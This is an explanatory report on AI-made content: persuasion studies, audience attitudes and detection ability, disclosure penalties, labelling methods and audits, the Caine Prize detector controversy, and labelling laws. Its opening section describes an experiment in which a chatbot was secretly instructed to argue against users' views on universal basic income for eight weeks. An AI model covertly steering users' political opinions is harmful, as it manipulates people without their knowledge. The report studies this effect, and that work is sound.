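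Velez and colleagues tested how much of the attitude change seen in experiments also occurs in everyday use. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. It did this for eight weeks. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

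| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation therefore had a persuasion rate of at least 21%, well above the 3% to 8% for Fox News's wider audience, although people answered immediately after the conversation. Hidden persuasion had an effect about a tenth as large, and it was only just statistically significant.

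One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third had seen one, so the researchers tried to prompt more conversations about economics by adding an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggesting economic topics on the home page.

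But low exposure explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If those additional people had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), over five times the actual shift. The hidden arguments were much weaker, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect had probably also faded by the final survey.

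Participants who received hidden persuasion also found the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Users would be more likely to notice the persuasion if a company made its chatbot argue more forcefully.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. Most political issues come up less often. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026 concerned elections or voting. On the other hand, the participants knew they were in a study, and a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of just changing its instructions.

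### One model with many users

A small shift can matter more than a large one if it reaches enough people. If 40% of a population read AI answers with the same slant and moved by 1 point, the average would move by 0.4 points, four times as much as in the earlier example. Human writers lean in many directions, so their biases partly cancel out across a population, whereas a slant in one widely used model pushes all its users the same way.

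There is some evidence that AI answers are more uniform than ordinary search results. *The Rise of AI Search* finds them less varied in every category of information it covers. But competing AI systems do not all give the same answers. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compares the 100 websites that OpenAI's search tool used most with those in traditional Google results and finds an overlap of only 24% to 25%. People who use different systems may therefore get answers with different slants.

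Small effects could also build up if people use the same chatbot for years. Velez and colleagues saw no clear sign of this in their weekly surveys, but eight weeks may be too short. A persistent slant has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outsiders might detect it by regularly asking the same questions and looking for changes.

None of these studies looked for a change in public opinion caused by the growth of AI-made content. To detect one, researchers would need something like the spread of Fox News, which reached some American towns before others. Google's launch of AI Overviews in the United States before Germany and France offers a similar comparison. But the American launch came six months before a presidential election, so it would be hard to separate the effect of Overviews from that of the campaign.

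## Whether audiences avoid AI-made content

Audiences will avoid AI-made content only if they prefer human work, know which items are AI-made, and act on their preference when they choose what to read or play, but surveys measure only the preference.

### What people say

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the polling company YouGov surveyed roughly 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) on how comfortable they were with news made in different ways.

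| How the news is made | Very or somewhat comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly by a journalist, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a journalist | 62% |

More than a third of people did not say they were comfortable even with wholly human news, so the 12% figure for AI-made news partly reflects how people feel about news in general. The 50-point gap between the two is better evidence of a preference for human work. Comfort also depends on the task, with 55% accepting AI for correcting spelling and grammar but only 19% accepting an artificial presenter or author. People mostly expected AI to make news cheaper to produce and less trustworthy.

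In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 20% of people said they trusted news from AI chatbots, including 44% of chatbot users and 17% of non-users. Chatbot news is often a summary of human reporting, so people might answer differently about an AI-made article in a newspaper. The "users" also seem to be only the 10% of people who get news from a chatbot each week, since that share gives the right average (0.10 × 44 + 0.90 × 17 ≈ 20). This small group probably chose chatbots as a news source partly because they already trusted them.

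The research firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for the music streaming service Deezer in October 2025. Among those who used streaming services, 40% said they would skip AI-made music without listening and 45% wanted to filter it out. But 66% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity, so at least 6% said they would both skip it and try it. Stated intentions like these are a weak guide to what people will play.

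### Whether people can tell

The same survey included a blind test in which participants heard three tracks, two of them AI-made, and had to say which were AI-made. In a widely quoted result, 97% failed. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, so about 12% should have passed by luck. Only 3% did, which suggests these particular tracks misled people. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. A test with one set of tracks cannot show how often people recognise AI-made music in general.

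*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used many more songs. It paired AI-made songs posted on Reddit with songs by independent artists, and analysed the answers of 308 listeners who each heard four pairs. When listeners picked one song as AI-made, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing. They were right 66% of the time if the two songs sounded alike, probably because the similarity made the remaining differences easier to hear.

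But listeners picked one song as the AI-made one in only 57% of their answers. In the rest they said that both or neither were AI-made, or that they couldn't decide, so only about a third of all answers were correct. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music tools. AI-made songs are harder to spot in ordinary listening than in this test, because people hear one song at a time and nobody has told them that it may be AI-made. The songs in the test also date from February 2025 or earlier, and song generators have improved since.

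Readers do no better with poems. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates each judged six poems. They thought 54% of the human-written poems and 52% of the AI-written ones were by humans. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) reports a test with 16 people who knew English poetry well. They correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written a poem 45% of the time. They thought 54% of the AI-written poems were by humans, compared with 43% of the human-written ones.

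Whether people prefer human-written fiction to AI-written fiction depends on the reader. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes a blind comparison of human and AI excerpts by 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers. When models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, the trained readers preferred the human writing by odds of between six and eight to one. The other readers thought the AI excerpts were better written, though they hardly agreed with one another about which excerpts were better. The study tested which writing readers preferred, not whether they could recognize AI writing, but it suggests that most readers don't dislike AI prose for how it reads.

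AI-written stories differ from human ones in their narrative choices. In *StoryScope* (2026), software that used only those choices could still tell the two apart very reliably after the researchers had edited the stories for style. Human writers made rarer choices. But most readers see one story at a time, so they have little chance of noticing that thousands of other AI-written stories are built the same way.

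### The disclosure penalty

People often rate a work lower if they think AI made it. To measure this *disclosure penalty*, researchers show the same painting or story to two groups and tell only one of them that it is AI-made. Any difference in ratings must come from what people believe about the maker, since the work is identical.

The penalty is best documented in visual art. De Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, averaged 49 measurements from 26 studies and found a moderate penalty on judgements involving knowledge and meaning. By convention, "moderate" means around half a standard deviation. The whole analysis used 191 measurements from experiments published between 2017 and 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*. The size of the penalty varied with people's age and the style of art, and De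 Rooij doubts that it is permanent.

Results for writing conflict. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that people rated many kinds of creative writing lower when told AI was involved, even if it had only helped. They seemed to find the writing less authentic, and none of the remedies the researchers tried removed the penalty. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable penalty for short stories. Readers gave stories labelled as human-written an average of 4.72 and the same stories labelled as AI-written 4.52, a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations. Stories with no label scored lowest, at 4.37. With only about 85 readers per label, the true effect could be anything from a small advantage for AI to a penalty of more than 0.4 standard deviations, so this experiment contradicts the others less than it seems to.

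Whether people like music less when they think AI composed it depends on what they expect. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, describes an experiment in which this belief lowered people's liking for classical excerpts but made no consistent difference for electronic music.

A lower rating does not always change what people do. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 British adults an article about protests in California from the news site The Conversation. It came with either an agency photograph or a closely matched AI-made image, and some people also saw a credit or an AI label underneath. Participants could then sign up for the site's newsletter.

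| Image with the article | Thought it was AI-made | Signed up |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI-made, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI-made, with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Sign-ups hardly differed, and the study was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 8 points. People who thought the image was AI-made were about 10 points less likely to sign up, even if they had seen the real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that belief drives behaviour. But they asked about the image after the sign-up decision and did not assign beliefs at random, so people who already disliked the site may have been more likely to say its image was AI-made. When the researchers used only the change in belief caused by the label, people who believed the image was AI-made rated the site lower, but the estimate for sign-ups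 was too imprecise to show an effect.

People sometimes stop using AI, as many did when Agarwal and Sen directed them to Google's AI Mode, but they may simply have found it less convenient than a list of links.

### An experiment with newspaper readers

The best evidence on how people behave comes from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026). It tested how readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung respond when they discover how hard AI-made images are to spot. Süddeutsche Zeitung is a large, widely respected German newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers, and one of the researchers works there.

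In late February and early March 2025, the newspaper invited people to take a short quiz, emailing subscribers and showing a pop-up to 1% of its website's visitors. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which picture in each pair was AI-made. The control group saw similar but real photographs and had to say which countries they showed.

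The AI quiz was very hard. People got 28% of the questions right, close to the 25% they would have got by guessing among the four possible answers. Only about 2% got all three questions right. The control group got 88% of its questions right.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up by 0.31 standard deviations |
| Trust in news outlets and social media platforms | Down by about 0.05 standard deviations |
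| Visits to Süddeutsche Zeitung, first three days | Up by 2.5% |
| Subscriptions cancelled within five months | About 2.9%, compared with 4.1% in the control group |
| Amount people said they would pay for news | No detectable change |

Readers' trust in the newspaper fell slightly, by about 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 out of 3, but they visited it more and were less likely to cancel their subscriptions. The figures for visits and cancellations cover only the roughly 6,000 people whose survey answers the researchers could link to their accounts. The extra visits seem to have gone to news about politics and the economy, since visits to sports articles did not change.

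Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which readers want accurate information and every outlet makes some errors. In the model, AI fakes raise the variance of those errors by Δ at an ordinary outlet but by only *α*Δ at one that is good at checking, where *α* is between 0 and 1. For example, if Δ = 2 and *α* = 0.25, the ordinary outlet's variance might rise from 2 to 4 and the careful outlet's from 1 to 1.5. Both outlets are less trustworthy than before, but the gap between their variances has grown from 1 to 2.5, so more readers choose the careful one.

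The effect on cancellations is less certain than the one-third reduction suggests. The reduction amounts to about 37 subscriptions among some 3,000 people who took the AI quiz, and the true difference could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The effect also lasted oddly long for a four-minute quiz. The effect on visits was no longer statistically significant after five days, but the gap in cancellations kept growing, from 0.4 points after two months to 1.2 after five. Perhaps a few extra visits strengthened the habit of visiting. In a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026, the researchers found no effect on concern or trust.

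Failing a hard quiz might also change how people behave, whatever the quiz is about. In the control group, people who found their quiz hard behaved much like those who found it easy, though few found it hard. A larger trial with about 150,000 subscribers, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, ended in October 2025 and should allow a more precise estimate.

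### Which outlets could benefit

The model predicts that the most trusted outlets will gain readers and be able to raise their prices, while less trusted ones will have to cut theirs. The experiment supports the predicted gain in readers for one newspaper that its readers already trusted almost completely, but people did not say they would pay more. It did not test what happens to a tabloid or a new website, or show which outlets the extra attention came from.

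The increase in visits came from the paper's heaviest readers, with no detectable change among light readers. A change among light readers may have been missed, because they visited only about once every three days and the estimate for them is compatible with a rise or fall of around 20%. Still, the result applies better to outlets that already have a loyal audience than to those that need to find one.

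Other surveys suggest that readers may distinguish between outlets. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 43% of people expected large differences in how responsibly news outlets would use AI, and 28% expected small ones. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that people still largely trust the news providers they know best. A newspaper could lose that trust if readers learned that it had been publishing AI-made articles without saying so, as many American papers do.

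### The risk of general distrust

People who learn that fakes are hard to spot could also stop believing anything. The quiz in Germany lowered trust in the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF and in TikTok, although it had nothing to do with any of them. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) found that information about generative AI made news less believable. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Miotto, Priante and Li, 2025) reports that drawing attention to deepfakes disrupts the credibility and sharing of news on social media, and that the countermeasures it studied did not affect engagement with the deepfake itself.

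People also suspect genuine work of being AI-made. In the British newsletter experiment, people were as likely to call the real photograph AI-made as the AI-made image when neither had a caption. They had to answer yes or no, and the question itself may have raised doubts that few would otherwise have had. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, only about 15% said they often or always suspected that a news story contained unlabelled AI. But if half of an audience would mistake a real photograph for an AI-made one, the photographer benefits little from the public's preference for human work.

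Trust in news overall has fallen to 37%, the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, and it fell in 29 of the 48 countries and territories in the 2026 survey. This is weak evidence about AI's effect, because trust was already declining in many countries before chatbots became popular, and the survey does not isolate a cause. The experiments support only the smaller claim that reminders about AI lower trust a little, at least for a while, and the German readers did not give up on news. Nobody has tested whether years of such reminders would have a larger effect.

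### When nobody says who made it

In late 2024 a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked readers which ones a human had made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median participant got 60% right, and the two pictures that people most often named as their favourite were AI-made.

Participants thought their own favourite was human-made 77% of the time, while other people thought the same pictures were human-made 55% of the time. This gap appeared for both AI-made and human-made favourites. Among the participants most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of those who liked AI art most. Choosing at random would have given 52%, so even strong hostility made little difference to what people picked. Whatever the group's attitude to AI art, at least a third of its members had an AI-made favourite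 that they believed was human-made.

The test may exaggerate how well AI does with the public, since people who make AI art supplied the pictures and the participants were readers of one blog. Participants also named a favourite only after judging all 50 pictures, so some may have considered only those they had judged to be human. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Porter and Machery, in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a human had written it.

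One explanation is that people treat their enjoyment as a sign that a human made the work. If so, a preference for human work protects human creators least against the best AI-made work, because people who enjoy it don't suspect that AI made it. The preference protects them more against careless AI-made content, which people would probably avoid anyway.

Market evidence supports the same conclusion. The Velvet Sundown gained about a million monthly listeners on Spotify before people found out it was an AI band, according to The Jerusalem Post. People have also bought novels on Amazon that contain substantial amounts of undisclosed AI text. Deezer labels AI-made music, so the low share of streams that music gets there is poor evidence of what listeners would choose if nobody told them.

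A preference for human-made work should protect that work best when audiences already know who made it, as with a familiar columnist or a band they have seen live. It should protect stock photographers and new novelists much less, because their customers can't easily check whether a person made the work.

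## Labels for AI-made content

A label could tell people whether AI made a picture or a story when they can't judge for themselves, but only if somebody knows which items to label. The maker can declare that AI was used, the item can carry a hidden signal, or a detector can estimate from the content whether AI made it.

### Declarations by the maker

Most social media platforms let people mark a post as AI-made when they upload it, and then display a label on it. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that all four offer this option. All but X also require users to mark realistic AI-made content, although Instagram's rule leaves out still images.

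Uploaders have reasons not to label AI-made content. Some studies find that labelled posts get less engagement, and people often rate work lower when they think AI made it. Uploaders who break the rules also face little risk of punishment, since *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only a few platforms do more than add the missing label. Even so, creators had added about 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok. Declarations work best for people who don't mind disclosing that they used AI, since someone who wants a fake to pass as real won't declare it. Even ordinary publishers often don't disclose their use of AI, including most of the American newspapers that ran AI-written articles.

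### Provenance data

The main standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Meta. When a tool that follows the standard makes a picture, it adds to the file a record of which tool made the picture and any edits. The tool also signs the record cryptographically so that software can detect tampering. When someone uploads the picture, the platform can read the record and add a visible label.

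The signal can get lost at every stage:

- **Creation.** Some tools add no record. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found no machine-readable signal in files from the image and video generator Luma.
- **Sharing.** A screenshot copies the picture without its record, as Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, point out.
- **Upload.** A platform may check for one kind of record and miss another. Meta AI marks its pictures with a simpler data field defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. IPTC reports that Instagram recognised some of these pictures, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.
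- **Display.** Instagram and YouTube put some labels in the post's description, one or two clicks away. Only 60% of the AI labels on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were directly visible.
- **Reposting.** Platforms often strip the original record from the file, so a person who downloads it and posts it elsewhere may spread an unmarked copy.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive when the attached record does not. Google's SynthID, for example, makes small changes to the pixels that people don't notice but Google's software can recognise. Rijsbosch and colleagues found it in 4 of 17 test files, which came from Google's Gemini, OpenAI and the video company Runway. After they passed the files through the platforms, most other signals had disappeared, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise their own.

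But a surviving watermark doesn't lead to a label unless the platform checks for it. TikTok and YouTube say they use C2PA data, among other signals, but neither lists another company's watermark.

Text needs a different kind of watermark, because any record attached to a file is lost when someone copies a paragraph out of it. One method works because a model usually has many acceptable ways to continue a sentence. At each step, the software uses a secret key to sort the possible next pieces of text into two halves, then slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can later count how many favoured pieces the text contains. In 200 pieces of unwatermarked text, the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7. A count of 130 would be over four standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such texts. SynthID's version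 for text is more elaborate but also works by influencing the choice of words.

An AI model can watermark its text with a pattern in its word choices. A short text has too few words for reliable detection, and rewriting can remove the pattern. People who run a freely available model on their own computer can also switch the watermark off.

### Detectors

Detection doesn't require cooperation from the uploader or the company that made the model. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of videos with labels rose sharply among those uploaded from July onwards. Instagram and YouTube each labelled one of the Luma files, which carried only a visible watermark, so both platforms seem to use more than hidden signals.

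YouTube lets creators remove a label based only on this detection system, but not one based on a more reliable signal. This protects creators from false alarms but also lets dishonest uploaders remove correct labels.

### How often platforms label AI-made posts

The online publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025, and the platforms labelled only 169. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools. Indicator ran a second audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and found that labelling depended on the tool, the platform and the device used for the upload.

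Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files from ten tools in September 2026. They also searched the platforms for subjects such as war, elections and disasters, and checked the results for deepfakes, meaning fakes realistic enough to pass as authentic.

| Audit | What the researchers checked | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, autumn 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 files on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |
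| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | 61% overall: Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes that other people had posted | 33% |

Labelling seems to be improving, but the audits used different tools, so Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% may exaggerate its progress. The September test also had only 17 files, so one more label on Instagram would have raised its score by 6 points. Neither TikTok nor YouTube labelled the OpenAI files they received, even though those files carried C2PA data.

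The upload tests are close to a best case for automatic labelling, because the researchers posted fresh files and left the signals intact. The 33% for deepfakes already in circulation is a better guide to what users see, but the sample had only 43 posts, so the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The researchers identified deepfakes by eye, so they probably missed the most convincing ones. The deepfakes in their sample had a median of 160,000 views.

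### What a missing label tells a viewer

Suppose that 250 of 1,000 items are AI-made, similar to the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for web pages, and that a platform correctly labels 30% of those 250. It labels 75 items and leaves 925 unlabelled, of which 175 are AI-made. So about 19% of the unlabelled items are AI-made, not much less than the 25% among all items.

With *s* for the supply share and *c* for the share of AI-made items that get a label, the AI-made share of unlabelled items is:

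*u* = *s*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *sc*)

If the platform labelled 61% of AI-made items, as in the September upload test, *u* would be about 12%, and at 90% it would be about 3%. A missing label is therefore informative only when the platform labels nearly all AI-made items.

Viewers may treat a missing label as a sign that a post is authentic long before labelling is thorough enough to justify this. A person who sees labels on some posts may assume that the platform has checked the rest. Researchers call this the *implied authenticity effect*.

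In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether labelling some AI images makes unlabelled images seem more authentic. In April 2025, 877 Instagram users in Germany each saw 12 posts, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images, and judged whether each event had happened. In two of the three groups, three of those six images were labelled. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the images they appeared on by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about 0.06.

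Some increase in trust in unlabelled images was justified. Half of the images were AI-made and half of those were labelled, so only a third of the unlabelled images were AI-made (0.5 × 0.5 / 0.75). If participants had known this and had nothing else to go on, their average confidence that an unlabelled image was real should have risen by 17 percentage points. It rose by about 2 points on a comparable scale, and seemed to rise more for real photographs than for unlabelled AI images, though the study was too small to be sure of this. On this evidence, people inferred too little from a missing label. The increase in trust could still do harm on a platform that labels very few fakes, or where people deliberately remove the signals that identify the most deceptive ones.

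In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling only some content made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this effect, so the effect is probably real but small.

### Labels about origin and labels about deception

The label "AI-generated" describes how an image was made, while "misleading" describes its possible effect on the viewer. An AI-generated image isn't necessarily misleading, since it can illustrate a true story, and a genuine photograph can mislead when it accompanies a lie.

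*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw a post with an AI-made image that fact-checkers or journalists had identified as misleading.

| Label | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| "AI-generated" (first experiment) | −0.14 |
| "False" (first experiment) | −0.23 |
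| "Manipulated" (first experiment) | −0.27 |
| AI-generated and could mislead people (second experiment) | −0.34 |

All the labels reduced belief, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. That may be fine for a harmless AI-made picture, but it does little to stop a fake from spreading. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between their two labels, perhaps because the text under "Misleading" also said that the post contained AI-made media.

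Every image in the American experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief counted as a success. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also tested true claims and human-made images. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half of the claims were true, and half of the images were AI-made. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels and one saw labels with some mistakes.

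People correctly rejected false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But the groups that saw labels believed fewer true claims with AI-made images, and more false claims with human-made ones. They seemed to take a label as a sign that a claim was false, and no label as a sign that it was true, even when some of the labels were wrong.

To measure the overall effect, the researchers used a score from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to doubt everything:

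*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The score for how well a person tells true claims from false ones is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of true claims the person believes, *F* is the share of false claims they believe, and *z* converts each share to a position on a bell curve. A score of zero means that the person can't tell them apart. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how sceptical participants were, this roughly corresponds to believing 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but there was no sign of the improvement that labels are meant to bring. Even so, three-quarters of the people who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

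A label's effect also depends on its wording and the explanation given with it. Altay and Gilardi, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that people trusted AI-labelled headlines less, even true ones, because they assumed that AI had written the whole story. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers reacted better to an AI-made news image when the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money. With either explanation, the image still reduced trust compared with a photograph.

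### Labels and persuasion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

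The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Labelling them as AI-written changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points. The label also didn't detectably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The great majority believed the authorship label, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

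The label described the AI as an expert, which may have made it more convincing than a plain "AI-generated" label. The researchers also chose policies that few people had firm views on. Older participants did respond less to messages labelled AI-written than to those labelled human-written.

Labels probably affect images and arguments differently. A picture of an explosion is evidence only if a camera recorded it, so learning that a model made it removes most of its value. An argument for importing cheaper medicines is just as strong if a model wrote it. Labels may therefore reduce the influence of fabricated images of events more than that of the persuasive chatbots and messages described earlier. But results for text vary. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative British sample and found few effects beyond the one in its title. The Debrief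 reports an experiment in which disclosing AI use made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

### The Caine Prize

Wrongly labeling work as AI-made can harm the person who made it, and can put a writer's career at risk. Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with the vaguer "AI info" after people complained that the original label had appeared on their own images.

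In October 2026 the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize, a leading award for African short fiction, for "The Blue Fighter". Within days, The Atlantic reported that Pangram's detector had classed all of the story as AI-generated except a quotation from another writer's poem. According to Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on family life during Zimbabwe's economic crisis. The accusation also relied on differences between the story and his earlier work. Kundizeza replied that writers can change and improve.

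The prize's organisers opened a review on 11 October. They interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator examined the data in the author's files. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, there were four drafts with up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and records showed the story developing between April and June 2025. On 11 November the trustees announced that they had found no evidence of AI use and that the award stood. They added that detectors alone are not a reliable basis for deciding who wrote something.

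Drafts can't rule out AI use, but they are much better evidence about a single story than a detector's score. Even at Pangram's 0.08% false-alarm rate on news, scanning 10,000 human-written stories would wrongly flag about eight, and the rate for literary fiction may be different.

*Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Kundizeza was relieved but said the affair "was not necessary in the first place". Some people on social media asked whether such accusations unfairly target Black authors, which can't be determined from one case. An author who had not kept drafts would have found it much harder to respond.

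The Caine Prize requires publishers to declare any AI use in the stories they submit for 2027. It bars AI translations and AI-generated text, including text that a person has rewritten, but allows spelling and grammar tools. The organisers must also get a writer's consent before they run a story through an AI detector, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026).

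### Labels for human-made work

If AI-made items become the norm, labeling the human-made ones may be easier. Human makers want such a label, whereas people who use AI to deceive have a reason to avoid an AI label. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest a "Human-made" label to limit the implied authenticity effect. They cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which adding a "Verified" label to some headlines stopped people from placing extra trust in unchecked ones.

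Photographs are the easiest case, because a camera can digitally sign a file when it takes the picture. Google's Pixel 10 phone does this for every photo, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, and YouTube shows a "Captured with a camera" notice on videos whose C2PA data supports it. The signature shows that a camera recorded the image, but not that the scene was genuine, since someone could photograph an AI-made picture on a screen.

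Some cameras can record a photo's origin when it is taken, but text has no equivalent. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, runs a "Human Authored" scheme that lets authors put a mark on their books if they declare that a person wrote the text. Minor uses of AI, such as spell-checking, are allowed. Like the Caine Prize's new declarations, the scheme depends mainly on honesty, although signing a false statement can have consequences that leaving TikTok's AI-content box unticked doesn't. If the mark helps sell books, people who mass-produce AI novels will also have a reason to lie.

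### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to build machine-readable marks into AI-made text, images, sound and video. People and organisations that use these systems must visibly disclose deepfakes. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. The September upload test took place during that period, so repeating it now might turn up more marked files. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

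People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt, which could exclude much of what appears on social media. Artistic and satirical works need only a discreet disclosure. The Act also requires a label on AI-made text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An article from a newsroom like Cleveland's, where a reporter and an editor check what the model wrote, would need no label.

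A code of practice published in 2026 explains how companies can comply and includes standard icons for AI-made content. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, makes the largest platforms reduce serious risks, including those to elections and public safety. It lists labelling deepfakes as one way to do so but doesn't strictly require it.

Other governments have divided the duties differently:

| Place | Who must label or mark what | Main limits |
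|---|---|---|
| China, since September 2025 | AI services must add visible labels and hidden data to text, images, sound and video; platforms must check uploads and label them | A service may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it |
| California, since August 2026 | Large AI providers must put hidden marks in images, video and sound and offer users a visible label; large platforms must display provenance data from January 2027 | Does not cover text |
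| India, since February 2026 | AI services must label and mark realistic images, sound and video; large platforms must ask uploaders to declare them and check the answers | Does not cover text or routine editing |
| South Korea, since January 2026 | Companies that offer generative AI must tell users and label its output | Does not apply to people who only use the tools |

China's rules are the broadest, and they penalise people who label human work as AI-made as well as those who remove labels. They also require platforms to label posts according to the strength of the evidence. Platforms label a post as AI-made if its metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-made if only the uploader says so, and as suspected if the platform only detects signs of AI. These categories give viewers more information than a single "AI-generated" label, though nobody seems to have tested whether viewers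 understand the difference.

Most of the AI text described in earlier sections would remain unlabelled under these laws. California's and India's laws do not cover text, and Europe's exempts text that an editor has checked. It does cover websites that publish AI-made news with no real editor, but many of their operators already invent journalists' names, so they are unlikely to label the news as AI-made.
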